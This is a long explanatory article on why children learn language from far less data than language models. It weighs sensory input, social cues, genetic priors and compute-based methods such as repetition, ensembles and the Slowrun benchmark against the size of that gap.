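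When the organisers checked again for the 2025 round whether prompting could replace fine-tuning, they found that models trained on so little text also could not learn robustly from examples in a prompt. They cite earlier work on induction heads, circuits inside a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it. In-context learning depends on these circuits, which appeared only after a model had processed 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. A Strict model that uses all ten passes processes about 1.3 billion. It is not known whether more passes over the same text would produce the circuits or whether they need more varied text.

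This matters for the argument between Patel and Knoche because Knoche relies on in-context learning to argue that trained models learn new tasks quickly. BabyLM has shown that a model can learn much of a language's grammar from a childhood's worth of words, but it has so far not produced a model that can use that language to learn something new, as a child does when someone explains the rules of a game.

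## Whether the senses or evolution supply the missing data

A BabyLM model gets a hundred million words and nothing else. A child hears words while seeing and handling things, usually with the speaker present, and is born with a brain that evolution has shaped. Knoche thinks these two advantages make up for much of the text that a child never reads, but Patel thinks neither does.

### What the eyes take in

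The best-known estimate of a child's visual input comes from Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist. The two optic nerves, which connect the eyes to the brain, have about two million fibres between them. LeCun assumes that each fibre carries 10 bytes a second, which makes 20 million bytes a second in all. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours (57.6 million seconds), and so has taken in about 1.15 petabytes (1.15 × 10^15 bytes). LeCun compared this with a training set of 10 trillion tokens, which takes up 20 terabytes at two bytes per token. By this estimate, the child has had more than 50 times as much data.

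Knoche thinks the rate per fibre is much too high. In 2006 Koch and colleagues measured the signals that guinea pig retinas send when viewing natural scenes, and estimated that a human retina sends about 10 million bits a second. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question and a byte is eight bits, so this comes to about 10 bits per fibre instead of LeCun's 80. Knoche adds only a fifth for the second eye, because both eyes see nearly the same scene. A 12-year-old has been awake for about 200 million seconds, which gives

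10 bits × 1 million fibres × 1.2 × 200 million seconds = 2.4 × 10^15 bits

Knoche converts the text to bits as well. Because English is so predictable, each character carries only about one bit of information, and a four-character token carries about four. By this estimate, a corpus of 40 trillion tokens, a little larger than DeepSeek's, holds 1.6 × 10^14 bits. The child's eyes have delivered 15 times as much. Knoche guesses that hearing, touch and the other senses might double the child's total.

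Published rates vary widely. *Artificial Visual Information Produced by Retinal Prostheses* gives averages of 13 and 21 bits a second for two groups of guinea pig cells, but only 2 to 3 for rabbit cells responding to flashes of light. According to *The restless brain*, about a million bits a second leave the retina and only 10,000 reach the layer of the visual cortex that receives them. LeCun has also used a lower figure of about a megabyte a second, quoted in *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models*. At that rate, a four-year-old has seen roughly 10^14 bytes. In The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, LeCun gives 10^14 bytes as the size of all the text on the internet, which would take a person about 400,000 years to read.

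The table applies each rate to the same 200 million seconds and compares the total with the same 40 trillion tokens.

| Estimate | Bits a second | Visual input by age 12, relative to the text |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun, 10 bytes per fibre | 160 million | 200 times |
| Knoche, 10 bits per fibre | 12 million | 15 times |
| LeCun, a megabyte a second | 8 million | 10 times |
| Signals leaving one retina, lower estimate | 1 million | 1.25 times |
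| Signals reaching the visual cortex | 10,000 | one eightieth |

The child has had either more data than the model or far less, depending on which of the last two rows is used, even though both rows come from the same source.

A large total of sensory data is also weak evidence about language. The 100 million words that a child has heard by 13 come to about half a billion bits, at four bits per token. At Knoche's rate, an afternoon of looking out of a car window delivers about 300 times as many. Most of them repeat what the child saw a moment earlier, and Knoche's estimate does not correct for repetition over longer periods. Byrnes also objects that leading models train on images too, so a fair comparison would add those to the model's total.

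### Why a count in tokens comes out lower

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel estimates that everything a person senses from birth to adulthood amounts to tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, far less than a leading model's training text. He doesn't show how he calculated this, but his estimate differs from Knoche's result mostly because they use different units.

Many vision models cut a picture into small squares and treat each square as a token. A colour square of 16 by 16 pixels takes 6,144 bits to store uncompressed, whereas a text token carries about four bits of information. Counting each as one token makes the amount of visual data look much smaller, relative to text, than it does in bits.

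The total also depends on how often the program takes a picture. The 100,000 waking hours behind Patel's word count come to 360 million seconds. One picture a second, at 256 by 256 pixels, gives 256 tokens a second and 92 billion by adulthood, in the middle of Patel's range. At 24 pictures a second, the rate of a cinema film, the total is 2.2 trillion, and with sharp enough pictures it would pass DeepSeek's 33 trillion. Because the number of tokens in a childhood depends on the picture rate and sharpness chosen, neither Patel's figure nor Knoche's can show how much the senses help with language.

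### Children who cannot see or cannot hear

Children who miss most of the usual input provide a better test. Byrnes guesses that more than 99 per cent of the sensory data reaching the brain is visual. Yet he points out that people born blind are about as capable as anyone else, except at tasks that need sight. Patel makes the same argument about blind and deaf people. Neither cites studies, but research on child development largely supports what they say about blindness.

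In 2024 Erin Campbell, Marisa Casillas and Elika Bergelson compared the vocabularies of 40 children born blind with those of more than 6,500 sighted children. The blind children, who were about two years old on average, were roughly half a year behind in the words they said, though the delay varied widely. Both groups said much the same mix of words, including the proportion of nouns and how concrete the words were.

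If a blind child of 24 months says about as many words as a sighted child of 18 months, the blind child has needed about a third more speech to learn them. This is a rough estimate of how much sight helps, and it applies only to early vocabulary. But a third more speech is a very small increase, given that the blind child lacks nearly all the bits in Knoche's total.

Deaf children whose parents sign to them learn to sign on about the same timetable as hearing children learn to speak, so a child can learn language without sound. But more than nine in ten deaf children have hearing parents, and many of these children get little language they can perceive in their first years, so they show what happens when the missing input is language itself.

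The harm from learning a first language late can last for life. In 1990 the psychologist Elissa Newport reported tests of deaf adults who had used American Sign Language every day for decades. Some had learned it from birth, some when they started school between four and six, and some only after twelve. All three groups handled basic word order well, but the later people had started, the less consistently they used the parts of signs that function like English word endings.

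A deaf child with no sign language still sees everything a hearing child sees. Byrnes guesses that this is nearly all of the usual sensory data, but it does not make up for the missing language. A blind child hears language without the visual data and learns it normally, after a delay. This evidence suggests that children do not need a large amount of visual input to learn a language, and that such input cannot replace hearing or seeing the language itself.

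Patel also says that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far less than 200 million words, yet become fully intelligent adults. He doesn't say how many words they take in. A child in a signing family may see as much language as a hearing child hears, so this part of his argument is weak.

The studies also don't rule out a role for the other senses. A blind toddler can feel the cup that a parent is naming, hear where it lands and ask for it back. In the 1980s, Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman found that a blind girl understood "look" to mean exploring something with her hands. No child learns language from words alone, as a text-only model does, so nobody knows how well a person would learn that way.

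### Sixty-one hours with a camera

Researchers can also give a model some of what a child sees and test whether it learns words faster. Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, used recordings from a camera that a boy called Sam sometimes wore on his head between the ages of 6 and 25 months. They extracted 600,000 still frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances from 61 hours of video, about 1 per cent of his waking life in that period.

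The model has two networks. One turns a frame into a list of numbers, and the other does the same with an utterance. Training makes the two lists more alike when the frame and the utterance occurred together, and less alike when they did not. If adults often say "ball" when a ball is in view, the numbers for the word gradually come to resemble the numbers for pictures of balls. Psychologists call this cross-situational learning, because the meaning of "ball" becomes clear only over many scenes.

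To test the model, Vong and colleagues gave it a word and four pictures, so guessing would score 25 per cent. On frames from Sam's life, covering 22 concepts, it chose correctly 61.6 per cent of the time. CLIP, a model of the same general kind trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, scored 66.7 per cent. A copy of Vong's model trained on randomly mismatched frames and utterances scored 26.7 per cent, which confirms that the original model learned the words from the real pairings.

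The model did much worse on unfamiliar pictures of single objects against a white background, scoring 34.7 per cent across 64 concepts, while CLIP scored 99.4. Scientific American's *A Camera-Wearing Baby Taught an AI to Learn Words* reports that the model was very good at "sand" and "car" but no better than guessing at "hand" and "room", whereas children find different words easy and hard. The article adds that the model learned nouns for visible things but no verbs, grammar or abstract ideas.

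Later work suggests that the result does not depend on Sam or on an unrealistic number of repetitions. In *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (2025), Vong and Lake trained separate models on recordings of three children and found that each could learn links between words and objects. Those models went through shuffled recordings hundreds of times. In *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026), Norman, Lake and Ren trained a model in one pass, in chronological order, and let it revisit stored moments. Its performance was much closer to that of the conventionally trained model than the performance of earlier one-pass methods had been.

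### More video, and where it fails

Sixty-one hours is very little, and far more video might produce a far better learner. In *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences*, Frank, Tan and colleagues (2026) used 2,441 hours from 48 children. With the largest amount of data, their best model picked the right one of four unfamiliar pictures 81.6 per cent of the time.

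But that model got the best score with a vision network that had already trained on about 1.7 billion images from the internet, far more than any child could sort through. Only the links between words and pictures came from the small amount of language in the children's recordings. When Frank and colleagues replaced the vision network with one trained only on the children's video, accuracy was far lower at every scale, although still above chance. Both kinds of network could sort clean pictures of the test objects almost perfectly, but those trained on the children's video were much less useful for linking words to objects in cluttered rooms.

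In *EgoBabyVLM*, Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) trained two kinds of model on 863 hours of video from children's head cameras, with no outside data, and tested how well they matched words and sentences with pictures. All the test words appeared in the models' training text. The models scored 53.6 and 50.5 per cent, where guessing would score 50. The same designs scored 66.5 and 61.9 per cent after training on a similar amount of captioned photographs.

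Lin and colleagues then reassigned captions at random. Even with three quarters of them reassigned, the better design scored 61.2. So a model learned more from photographs with mostly wrong captions than from video of real family life. The photographs were also cleaner and more varied, but the main problem with the video is that people rarely describe what a child can see. A parent dressing a toddler may be talking about lunch, or to someone in the next room.

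Video did not improve the models' language either. The two text networks scored 72.4 and 58.8 on tests of grammar and meaning before Lin and colleagues trained them together with the children's video, and 71.4 and 54.6 afterwards. BabyLM's image track was similarly disappointing. Its pictures were mostly web photographs, which might explain that result, but the children's video came from head cameras. Current methods seem unable to turn what a child sees into better language, which could mean that sight contributes little or that the methods use it badly. The small language delay in blind toddlers suggests that the first explanation is at least partly right.

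Frank and colleagues also compared their models with children's progress. By their first birthday, children have been awake for about 4,000 hours, longer than all the video in the study, but recognise few of the test words. They then learn very quickly during their second year, whereas the models start learning at once and improve slowly. Training on pictures did not produce this acceleration, which was also missing from Frank's text-only experiments, so something else about the child must change during that year. Frank and colleagues suggest memory, attention, concepts or an understanding of other people.

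### A learner that only listens

*The Richness of Experience* (Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from Uri Hasson's laboratory at Princeton, takes the opposite approach and leaves out vision. The researchers consider most other recordings of children too sparse to show how one child learns. They put cameras and microphones in 15 homes and recorded for 12 to 14 hours a day over a child's first thousand days. The preprint covers eight of the children, with 6 to 27 million transcribed words each. Frank's estimate of 561,000 words a month would give about 18 million over the typical recording period, so the two methods agree fairly well.

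The learner starts with random parameters and no knowledge of sounds or words. One network learns to divide speech into units of 20 milliseconds, and a second learns to predict which unit comes next. When a sequence of units becomes reliably predictable, the program counts it as learned and stores it in a dictionary. The learner hears one day's speech at a time, in chronological order, and ends each day by rehearsing some speech from earlier days, mostly recent ones.

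Raviv and colleagues report that the learner found units corresponding to the sounds of English and learned thousands of words, and that its vocabulary grew about as fast as the matching child's. Without the rehearsal, it would not have kept pace. In their account, the amount of speech a child hears is enough to pick out words without sight.

The learner achieves less than the word "vocabulary" suggests. It recognizes "cup" as a familiar run of sounds but doesn't link it to a meaning, while the parents' checklists record words that children understand or say. Raviv and colleagues also set the amount of rehearsal, the number of updates per hour and the learning rate separately for each child, which makes a close match easier to get. The learner's input was synthetic speech generated from transcripts of the recordings, so it lacked the background noise and echoes that a baby has to cope with.

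### What other people add

Children also learn from other people, and this may matter more than their senses. Caroline Rowland and colleagues (2025), whose framework the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics describes in *Brains over Bots*, stress how active children are. A baby crawls towards a new toy, puts it in its mouth and points at it, and an adult then names the toy. A model receives whatever text comes next in its training set, whether or not it can learn from that text yet.

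The framework doesn't measure how much data this saves, but the camera studies allow a rough estimate for nouns. Frank and colleagues had another AI model rate whether each utterance referred to something visible in its frame. About 10 per cent did, or perhaps 16 per cent after correction against human ratings. When they trained the best model on only these utterances, its accuracy rose from 81.6 to 88.8 per cent. Removing them from the full set greatly reduced accuracy. A learner who could tell when people are talking about something in view would therefore do better with a tenth of the data than with all of it.

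Vong and colleagues got a similar number another way, by training a simple classifier on hand-labelled frames. They worked out that one direct label was worth at least seven ordinary utterances containing the word.

Toddlers have this skill to some degree. They follow where a speaker is looking, and Frank and colleagues cite studies in which those who responded more strongly to such cues learned words faster. Children whose parents' speech was easier to connect with the scene also learned faster. These are correlations, and talkative, attentive parents may help in other ways. Even so, a roughly tenfold reduction in the data needed is plausible for words such as "spoon". The reduction should be much smaller for "because" or "Thursday", and for conversation about absent people and past events, which is most of what an older child hears.

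### What fits in the genome

Evolution had hundreds of millions of years to shape the brain, but the results could be passed on only through the genome. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each takes two bits to record, since there are four possible bases, so the genome holds about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Patel's figure of 3 gigabytes corresponds to one byte per base. At one byte per parameter, the 1.6 trillion parameters of DeepSeek-V4-Pro take up 1.6 terabytes, more than 2,000 times as much as the genome.

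A person therefore cannot inherit anything like a finished frontier model. The same conclusion follows from the brain's wiring, which has perhaps 150 trillion connections. Even if the genome only set the strengths of these connections, it would have one bit for every 25,000 of them, and it also has to specify the liver, the immune system and the rest of the body. Patel adds that only 1 to 2 per cent of the genome codes for proteins, though some of the remainder controls when and where genes are active.

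Size alone would not rule out an inherited language model as small as GPT-2, whose 124 million parameters would fit in 124 megabytes. But a baby learns whichever language the people around it use, and a child adopted abroad grows up speaking the new family's language. Evolution therefore cannot have stored the words or particular grammar of any language.

The genome can store instructions. The program that trains a large language model may be only a few hundred lines long, but it produces terabytes of parameters when run on enough text. The genome could similarly contain a rule for changing connections after each experience, a plan for which parts of the brain connect to which, and drives such as hunger, curiosity and an interest in faces and voices. None of these needs a separate instruction for each connection.

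Some evidence suggests that children add structure to the language they learn. When Nicaragua opened new schools for deaf children around 1980, the pupils had no shared sign language. They developed one, and younger children who joined them made its grammar more regular than it was in the older children's signing. Their ability to do this could not have come from the language they saw. It might be specific to language, or it might reflect a general habit of finding and extending patterns.

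Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, give an example of how much a compact design can reduce the data a learner needs, though in vision rather than language. Their model gets one full video frame and 10% of another from a fraction of a second later, and has to fill in the rest. Because the first frame shows what everything looks like, the visible pieces of the later frame mainly show what has moved.

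Short, fixed procedures then extract answers from the trained model without any labelled examples. For instance, one procedure finds the outline of a cup by shifting a small patch of the cup and checking which other pixels the model predicts will move with it.

Aw and colleagues trained the model on 868 hours of video from children's head cameras, about three months of waking life. It tracked motion and separated objects nearly as well as specialised systems, many of which had trained on human labels, and it judged which of two points was farther away with more than 90 per cent accuracy. A version trained on only 132 hours from one child did almost as well, even when it saw the video just once, in order of the child's age. Performance fell substantially when the researchers hid equal parts of both frames instead.

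They propose that evolution could have supplied this kind of design and its procedures, while experience supplied the parameters. The experiment shows that the idea can work, but not that babies' brains work this way. It also doesn't cover learning the names of things, and people had to choose the design. As Knoche says, citing evolution leaves the question unanswered until someone can say what the genome contains.

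### Installing a prior before the first sentence

Several teams have tried to give a language model a helpful prior without giving it more language. In 2025, Tom McCoy and Tom Griffiths described a way to distil a Bayesian prior into a neural network. They defined a prior over simple artificial languages, in which some kinds of pattern are more probable than others, and drew many languages from it. They trained the network on a few examples of each language, then adjusted its starting parameters so that it would learn the next one faster.

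The finished network could learn new artificial languages from a few examples, as a Bayesian model can, while an ordinary network needed far more. On real English speech to children, its predictions were only slightly better than an ordinary network's. The prior helped most with languages like those it came from, and English contains much more than the patterns found in those languages.

Pre-pretraining is a simpler approach in which a model trains on artificial data before ordinary text. Michael Hu and colleagues (2025) used strings of brackets, such as ([()][]), in which every bracket that opens must later close. To predict the closing brackets, a model has to keep track of which ones are still open. English requires something similar, since a reader who has reached the end of "The dogs that chased the cat" must still expect a verb for "the dogs". In a model with a billion parameters and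 1.6 billion tokens of training text, their method lowered the loss by about 0.6 per cent. It also matched the loss of a model trained only on ordinary text while using a third less text, which is an equivalent-data ratio of 1.5.

Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on cellular automata, which are grids of cells in which each cell repeatedly changes according to the state of its neighbours. A small network with random parameters supplies the rule for each grid, and the language model has to work out the rule from what it has seen so far. Training on 164 million tokens of this data lowered a 1.6-billion-parameter model's perplexity on ordinary text by 5.7 per cent. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so the loss fell by about 0.06. The model also reached a given loss 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast.

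Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining*, found much of this gain fragile. They repeated one of the cellular-automaton experiments and got a 5.4 per cent improvement. Then they changed the scale of the random numbers used to initialise the model's token representations. That change alone improved the ordinary model by 9 per cent, and the cellular automata made no difference under the new setting.

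They also found that, with 100 million tokens of text and a fixed limit of 10^18 operations, repeating the text more times worked better than using even 1 per cent of the operations on brackets, automata or another synthetic corpus. The two original methods also failed to help a model of 881 million parameters trained on 50 billion tokens. The models quickly lost their skill at the artificial task once training on ordinary text began. Mixing in the artificial data throughout training prevented this, but did not clearly improve their English.

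Evolution happened before the child was born, though, so the more relevant comparison with children gives a model the artificial practice as extra compute. When Stern and colleagues did this, the practice lowered the loss at 50 million and 100 million tokens of text, even with the better starting numbers, but the benefit had disappeared by a billion tokens. A general prior can therefore help a learner with a child's amount of language, as Knoche's argument requires, but the priors built so far help only a little.

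### How far these factors go

The measured savings in data are tiny next to a ratio of 250,000. Sight seems to reduce the speech a toddler needs for early vocabulary by about a quarter, a factor of 1.3. Knowing what people are talking about may reduce the data needed for concrete nouns by a factor of ten. The best artificial priors gave a factor of about 1.5, though Stern and colleagues later cast doubt on them. Multiplying the three factors gives about 20, which overstates the combined saving because they concern different skills and partly overlap.

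A gap of more than 10,000-fold remains. Much of it probably has little to do with the senses or evolution, because BabyLM models learn a lot of grammar without either, and much of a leading model's corpus is text no child needs. The senses probably matter most for everyday knowledge of the world, which toddlers, including blind toddlers, get by handling things and asking about them.

Models trained on as little text as a person encounters also lack the ability to learn a new game from one explanation. Evolution is a more likely source of that ability than the senses, but nobody has measured its contribution, and the genome sets only a loose limit on it. The genome's 750 megabytes could hold a learning rule much better than any researchers have found, or equally an ordinary rule and instructions to grow a very large brain.

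## How far computation can replace text

If evolution helped human learners partly by giving them a very large brain, AI developers can try to copy this by building larger models. They can also train a model on the same text many times, average the predictions of several models, or have a model rewrite the text in other words. All these methods use extra compute to learn more from a fixed amount of human writing. With 100 million tokens, the best combination so far does as well as a standard model trained on about 13 times as much text. A gain of this size is much less certain with trillions of tokens.

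### The size of the brain

The brain has 100 to 150 trillion synapses, the connections between its nerve cells. If each synapse counts as one parameter, the brain is 60 to 90 times as large as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them*, Vegesna, Baron and colleagues (2026) calculate that a person has about 500,000 synapses for every token of language they take in. That is ten million times the ratio usually used for language models, one parameter for every 20 tokens, which comes from the Chinchilla paper. Vegesna and colleagues think this difference helps explain the data-efficiency gap.

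A synapse is only loosely comparable to a parameter, and much of the brain deals with sight, movement and the body instead of language. But larger models need less text to reach a given loss, and the Chinchilla scaling law estimates how much less.

### An infinitely large model

The law, L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b, has a size term, A/N^a, and a text term, B/D^b. Compute is about 6ND, so on a fixed budget a developer who doubles the model has to halve the text. The best split is the one where a 1 per cent increase in either would lower the loss by the same amount:

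a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

At that point the size term is b/a times the text term, so the two together come to

(1 + b/a) × B/D^b

If the number of parameters then grows without bound, the size term disappears, and the text term can grow to fill the space it leaves. The smaller amount of text D' that gives the same loss satisfies

B/D'^b = (1 + b/a) × B/D^b

which rearranges to

D/D' = (1 + b/a)^(1/b)

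With the original Chinchilla exponents, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, the ratio is about 8.5. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the law, and their exponents give about 7. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) fits the same formula to newer models. Its exponents are rather different, 0.283 and 0.435, but they also give 8.5.

A model the size of the brain would get much of this benefit. With the original exponents, making a compute-optimal model 60 times larger cuts the text it needs by a factor of 5.6 and increases its training compute about 11-fold. On this estimate, size accounts for a factor of less than ten in the 250,000-fold gap.

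Better training methods might get past this limit, because Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the law to models that trained on each piece of text once, with the standard settings of the time. The formula may also be wrong for scarce data. It has separate terms for model size and amount of text, so it predicts that extra text helps a small model as much as a large one. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five sizes of model and four amounts of text, from 100 to 400 million tokens, tuning the number of epochs for each combination. Extra text helped the larger models more, presumably because a small model can't absorb everything in even the smallest corpus. The researchers also fitted several formulas to the three smaller corpora and used them to predict the losses on the largest. One that links size and text had about a fifth of the error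 of the Chinchilla formula.

### Training on the same text again

Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that up to four passes over the same text are nearly as good as new text, a finding Knoche mentions. They found that the value of each further pass falls quickly after that.

In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) measured the value of repetition more directly. They trained models for one pass on various amounts of new text, then worked out how much new text would have given the same loss as training on repeated text. A second pass was worth 87 to 102 per cent as much as the same amount of new text. The average value of a repeated token fell to half that of a new one after four or five passes for models with up to 20 training tokens per parameter, and after about ten for models with 300. When repeated tokens average half the value of new ones, five passes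 are worth as much as one pass over three times as much text (one full pass plus four at half value), but they use five times the compute of a single pass.

After too many passes, a model begins to memorise its training text and its loss on other text rises, which is called overfitting. Larger models overfit sooner. Chai and Xiong found that, on a fixed corpus, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion. If this trend continued, a brain-sized model trained on a childhood's worth of words would overfit even sooner. But Chai and Xiong used the same training recipe throughout, and stronger measures against overfitting change this result.

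### Fixed text and unlimited compute

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how to get the lowest loss from a fixed corpus with unlimited compute. They used 200 million tokens of web text. Their baseline, standard training with the number of epochs and parameters that worked best, reached a loss of 3.75. Larger models barely helped, and one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

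The first improvement was much stronger regularisation, meaning techniques that discourage memorising. Kim and colleagues used weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each step of training. A parameter stays large only if training on the text repeatedly reinforces it, so the model keeps patterns that recur throughout the corpus but tends to lose the wording of a single web page. For the largest models, the best weight decay was about 30 times the usual setting.

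With this change, the loss fell steadily as the models grew. With N in billions of parameters, it followed the curve

loss = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

The exponent is three times Chinchilla's 0.34, so doubling the model's size roughly halves the part of the loss that comes from its size. An infinitely large model would reach a loss of 3.43, which corresponds to an equivalent-data ratio of 2.29. Kim and colleagues' largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, already had a ratio of 2.09.

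The next step was an ensemble, a group of separately trained models that predict together. All of them train on the same 200 million tokens, but each starts from different random parameters and gets the text in a different order. To predict the next token, the ensemble averages its models' scores for each candidate.

An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each reached a loss below 3.43, the estimated limit for a single model of any size trained this way. One explanation is that text often contains several clues to the next word, and a single network tends to learn only some of them. Separately trained networks learn different clues, so combining them improves the predictions. The members of a large ensemble also work best with more epochs and less weight decay than a single model does. Each member overfits a little more, but averaging seems to cancel much of the effect.

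Kim and colleagues estimated that an infinite ensemble of infinitely large models would reach a loss of 3.17, which corresponds to an equivalent-data ratio of 5.17. They extrapolated this estimate from other extrapolations. The best ensemble they trained, with five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, had a ratio of 3.75. Training it took about 10^20 operations, assuming six operations per parameter per token, which is roughly ten times as many as for the single model with a ratio of 2.09.

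An ensemble also takes more computation to run, because every member has to process every token. Distillation, or training one model to imitate others, removes most of this extra computation. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight models generate text without a prompt, then trained a new model on a mixture of that text and the original corpus. The eight models had 300 million parameters each, and the ensemble's loss was 3.32. The new model, also with 300 million parameters, reached 3.36, while the best conventionally trained model of that size reached 3.57. The new model therefore kept 83 per cent of the ensemble's benefit at an eighth of its size.

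A single teacher could also produce a student of the same size that outperformed it. This is surprising because the teacher's writing adds no facts to those in the corpus. But the student starts from different random parameters, so it may combine what the teacher learned with what it learns on its own, much like an ensemble of two models.

Kim and colleagues report a bigger gain on mathematics. They took a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that Meta had already pretrained and trained eight copies on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. Together the copies averaged 40.6 per cent on three benchmarks, against 39.2 per cent for one copy trained on the full 73 billion tokens, which they count as a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency. But they tuned the training settings for the small corpus, while the run on the full corpus used settings from an earlier paper. One change, processing fewer examples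 per update, raised the small-corpus score from 30.6 to 34.5 per cent before they repeated any data or combined any models. Similar tuning might have improved the model trained on the full corpus, so 17.5 is probably too high.

### The Slowrun benchmark

Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) is a public contest that tests how far computation can replace text. Entrants train language models on 100 million tokens of web text, about 75 million words, which is close to what an average thirteen-year-old has heard. The main track has almost no limit on compute, and the lowest loss on unseen text wins.

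Q Labs, an AI research company, started the contest in late February 2026 with a single heavily regularised model, which it described as 2.4 times as data-efficient as an existing speed-training program. On 19 March it announced that an ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total had raised the figure to 10. Entrants had added models to the ensemble and had each new model learn partly from the one before it. They also used looping, which sends each token through some of the network's layers several times. This adds computation without adding parameters that could memorise the text.

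*q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, June 2026) describes a way to build a large ensemble with less computation, by saving many versions of one model as it trains instead of training every member from scratch. Each two-epoch cycle starts with large changes to the parameters, which push the model away from its previous solution, and ends with small ones, which let it settle into a new one. The program then saves a snapshot. After the first few cycles, the model also learns to match the predictions of its previous snapshot. Finally, a short fitting step on a little extra text sets each snapshot's weight in the average. This step often gives weight to snapshots that are mediocre alone but get right what the others get wrong.

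With two such runs of 128 epochs each, Mandal and colleagues reached a loss of 3.003. Eight separately trained models with the same total number of epochs reached 3.048, which q0 matched after only 56 epochs. A larger version, with five runs and 960 epochs in total, reached a loss of 2.987 and an equivalent-data ratio of 12.9, the highest ratio reported in Q Labs' papers on text.

That version processed 96 billion tokens, counting repeats, to match a standard model trained on 1.3 billion. This is about 75 times as many, and looping increases the compute needed for each token. The 256-epoch version does best with all 128 snapshots, which takes 128 times as much compute to run as one model, though 16 snapshots do almost as well. Distillation could reduce this compute, but Mandal and colleagues did not try it.

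Ensembles are a poor choice when compute is limited. With four epochs of training in total, Mandal and colleagues got a loss of 3.365 by training one model for all four, and 3.687 by training four models for one epoch each and averaging them. Training separate models became worthwhile only after a single model had nearly stopped improving.

### How a loss becomes a ratio

Slowrun calculates its ratios from the losses of nanochat, a family of standard models trained on different amounts of the same kind of text. *q0* gives the best loss for each amount.

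| Training tokens | Loss of the best nanochat model |
|---|---|
| 100 million | 4.732 |
| 200 million | 3.883 |
| 400 million | 3.367 |
| 600 million | 3.200 |
| 800 million | 3.126 |
| 1 billion | 3.046 |
| 1.2 billion | 3.003 |
| 1.4 billion | 2.967 |

Suppose that an entry trained on 100 million tokens reaches a loss of 3.16. The losses for 600 million and 800 million tokens are 3.200 and 3.126. The entry's loss is 54 per cent of the way from the first to the second (0.040 out of 0.074), so the equivalent amount of text is about 708 million tokens. This is about 7 times what the entry used, so its ratio is about 7.

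The next table applies the same conversion to some of Slowrun's records. Processor-hours are the length of the run in hours multiplied by the number of Nvidia H100 chips.

| Date in 2026 | Main change | Loss | Processor-hours | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 February | One model | 3.402 | 6 | 3.9 |
| 27 February | Eight models | 3.264 | 54 | 5.2 |
| 7 March | Each model learns from the one before | 3.126 | 130 | 8.0 |
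| 19 March | More looping and larger models | 3.045 | 700 | 10.1 |
| 23 April | More models and several smaller changes | 3.001 | 2,200 | 12.1 |

The first entry scores 3.9 here, rather than the 2.4 Q Labs originally announced, because the original figure used a stronger baseline. The model and its loss are the same. The rise from 2.4 to 10 is therefore partly due to the change of baseline. Measured against nanochat throughout, data efficiency improved about 2.6-fold between the first entry and 19 March. By 23 April it had improved about threefold, with roughly 350 times as many processor-hours.

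A weak baseline also inflates the ratio. Nanochat has a loss of 4.732 on 100 million tokens, while the model in *q0* reached 3.802 after one epoch on the same amount of text. That alone gives a ratio of 2.3. After four ordinary epochs the ratio was 4, and the hundreds of further epochs, the snapshots and the learned weights together multiplied that by a little over three. Kim and colleagues tuned the number of epochs in their baseline, which helps explain why their ratios are smaller.

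Where the curve is flat, small changes in the loss also produce large changes in the ratio. The larger version of q0 lowered the loss by 0.016, from 3.003 to 2.987, and its ratio rose by 0.9. Between 200 million and 400 million tokens, where the curve is steep, the same drop would have raised the ratio by only 0.06. At the level of the latest records, an error of 0.01 in the loss changes the ratio by about 0.5.

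### Rewriting the corpus

Another way to use compute is to have a model rewrite the corpus, so that later passes contain the same information in new forms. In 2025 Zitong Yang and colleagues described a method called synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, which finds pairs of related documents in a corpus, such as a news report about a flood and a guide to flood insurance, and trains a model to write one when given the other. The model then writes many new documents based on the originals, and developers train on the originals and the new documents together. Because the model learned only from the same corpus, it cannot add facts from elsewhere. Yang and colleagues found that this worked better than repeating the original text.

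Qin and colleagues compared simple paraphrasing with repetition of the original text. They used a small language model to rewrite each document up to 16 times, for example as a list of questions and answers or as a table, and trained models with 14 million to 600 million parameters on the results. Paraphrases were better for the smallest models and repetition was better for the larger ones, with the switch at roughly 94 million parameters when there were 20 tokens of original text per parameter.

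These results probably overstate the benefit of paraphrasing. The model that wrote the paraphrases had already trained on other text, so it could add knowledge that was not in the corpus, as may have happened with the Cosmopedia text in GPT-BERT's training data. Qin and colleagues also excluded the compute used to write the paraphrases from their totals.

### Diffusion models on limited text

A masked diffusion model learns by filling in hidden tokens, as BERT does, but the share hidden in each passage varies at random from almost none to all. To generate text, the model starts with blanks and fills them in over several steps. Like GPT-BERT, it gets new prediction tasks from the same text on each pass.

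In 2025 two groups, led by Jinjie Ni and Mihir Prabhudesai, reported that diffusion models beat ordinary next-token models when both were trained repeatedly on a small corpus. If they are right, developers could train on less text by switching to diffusion models.

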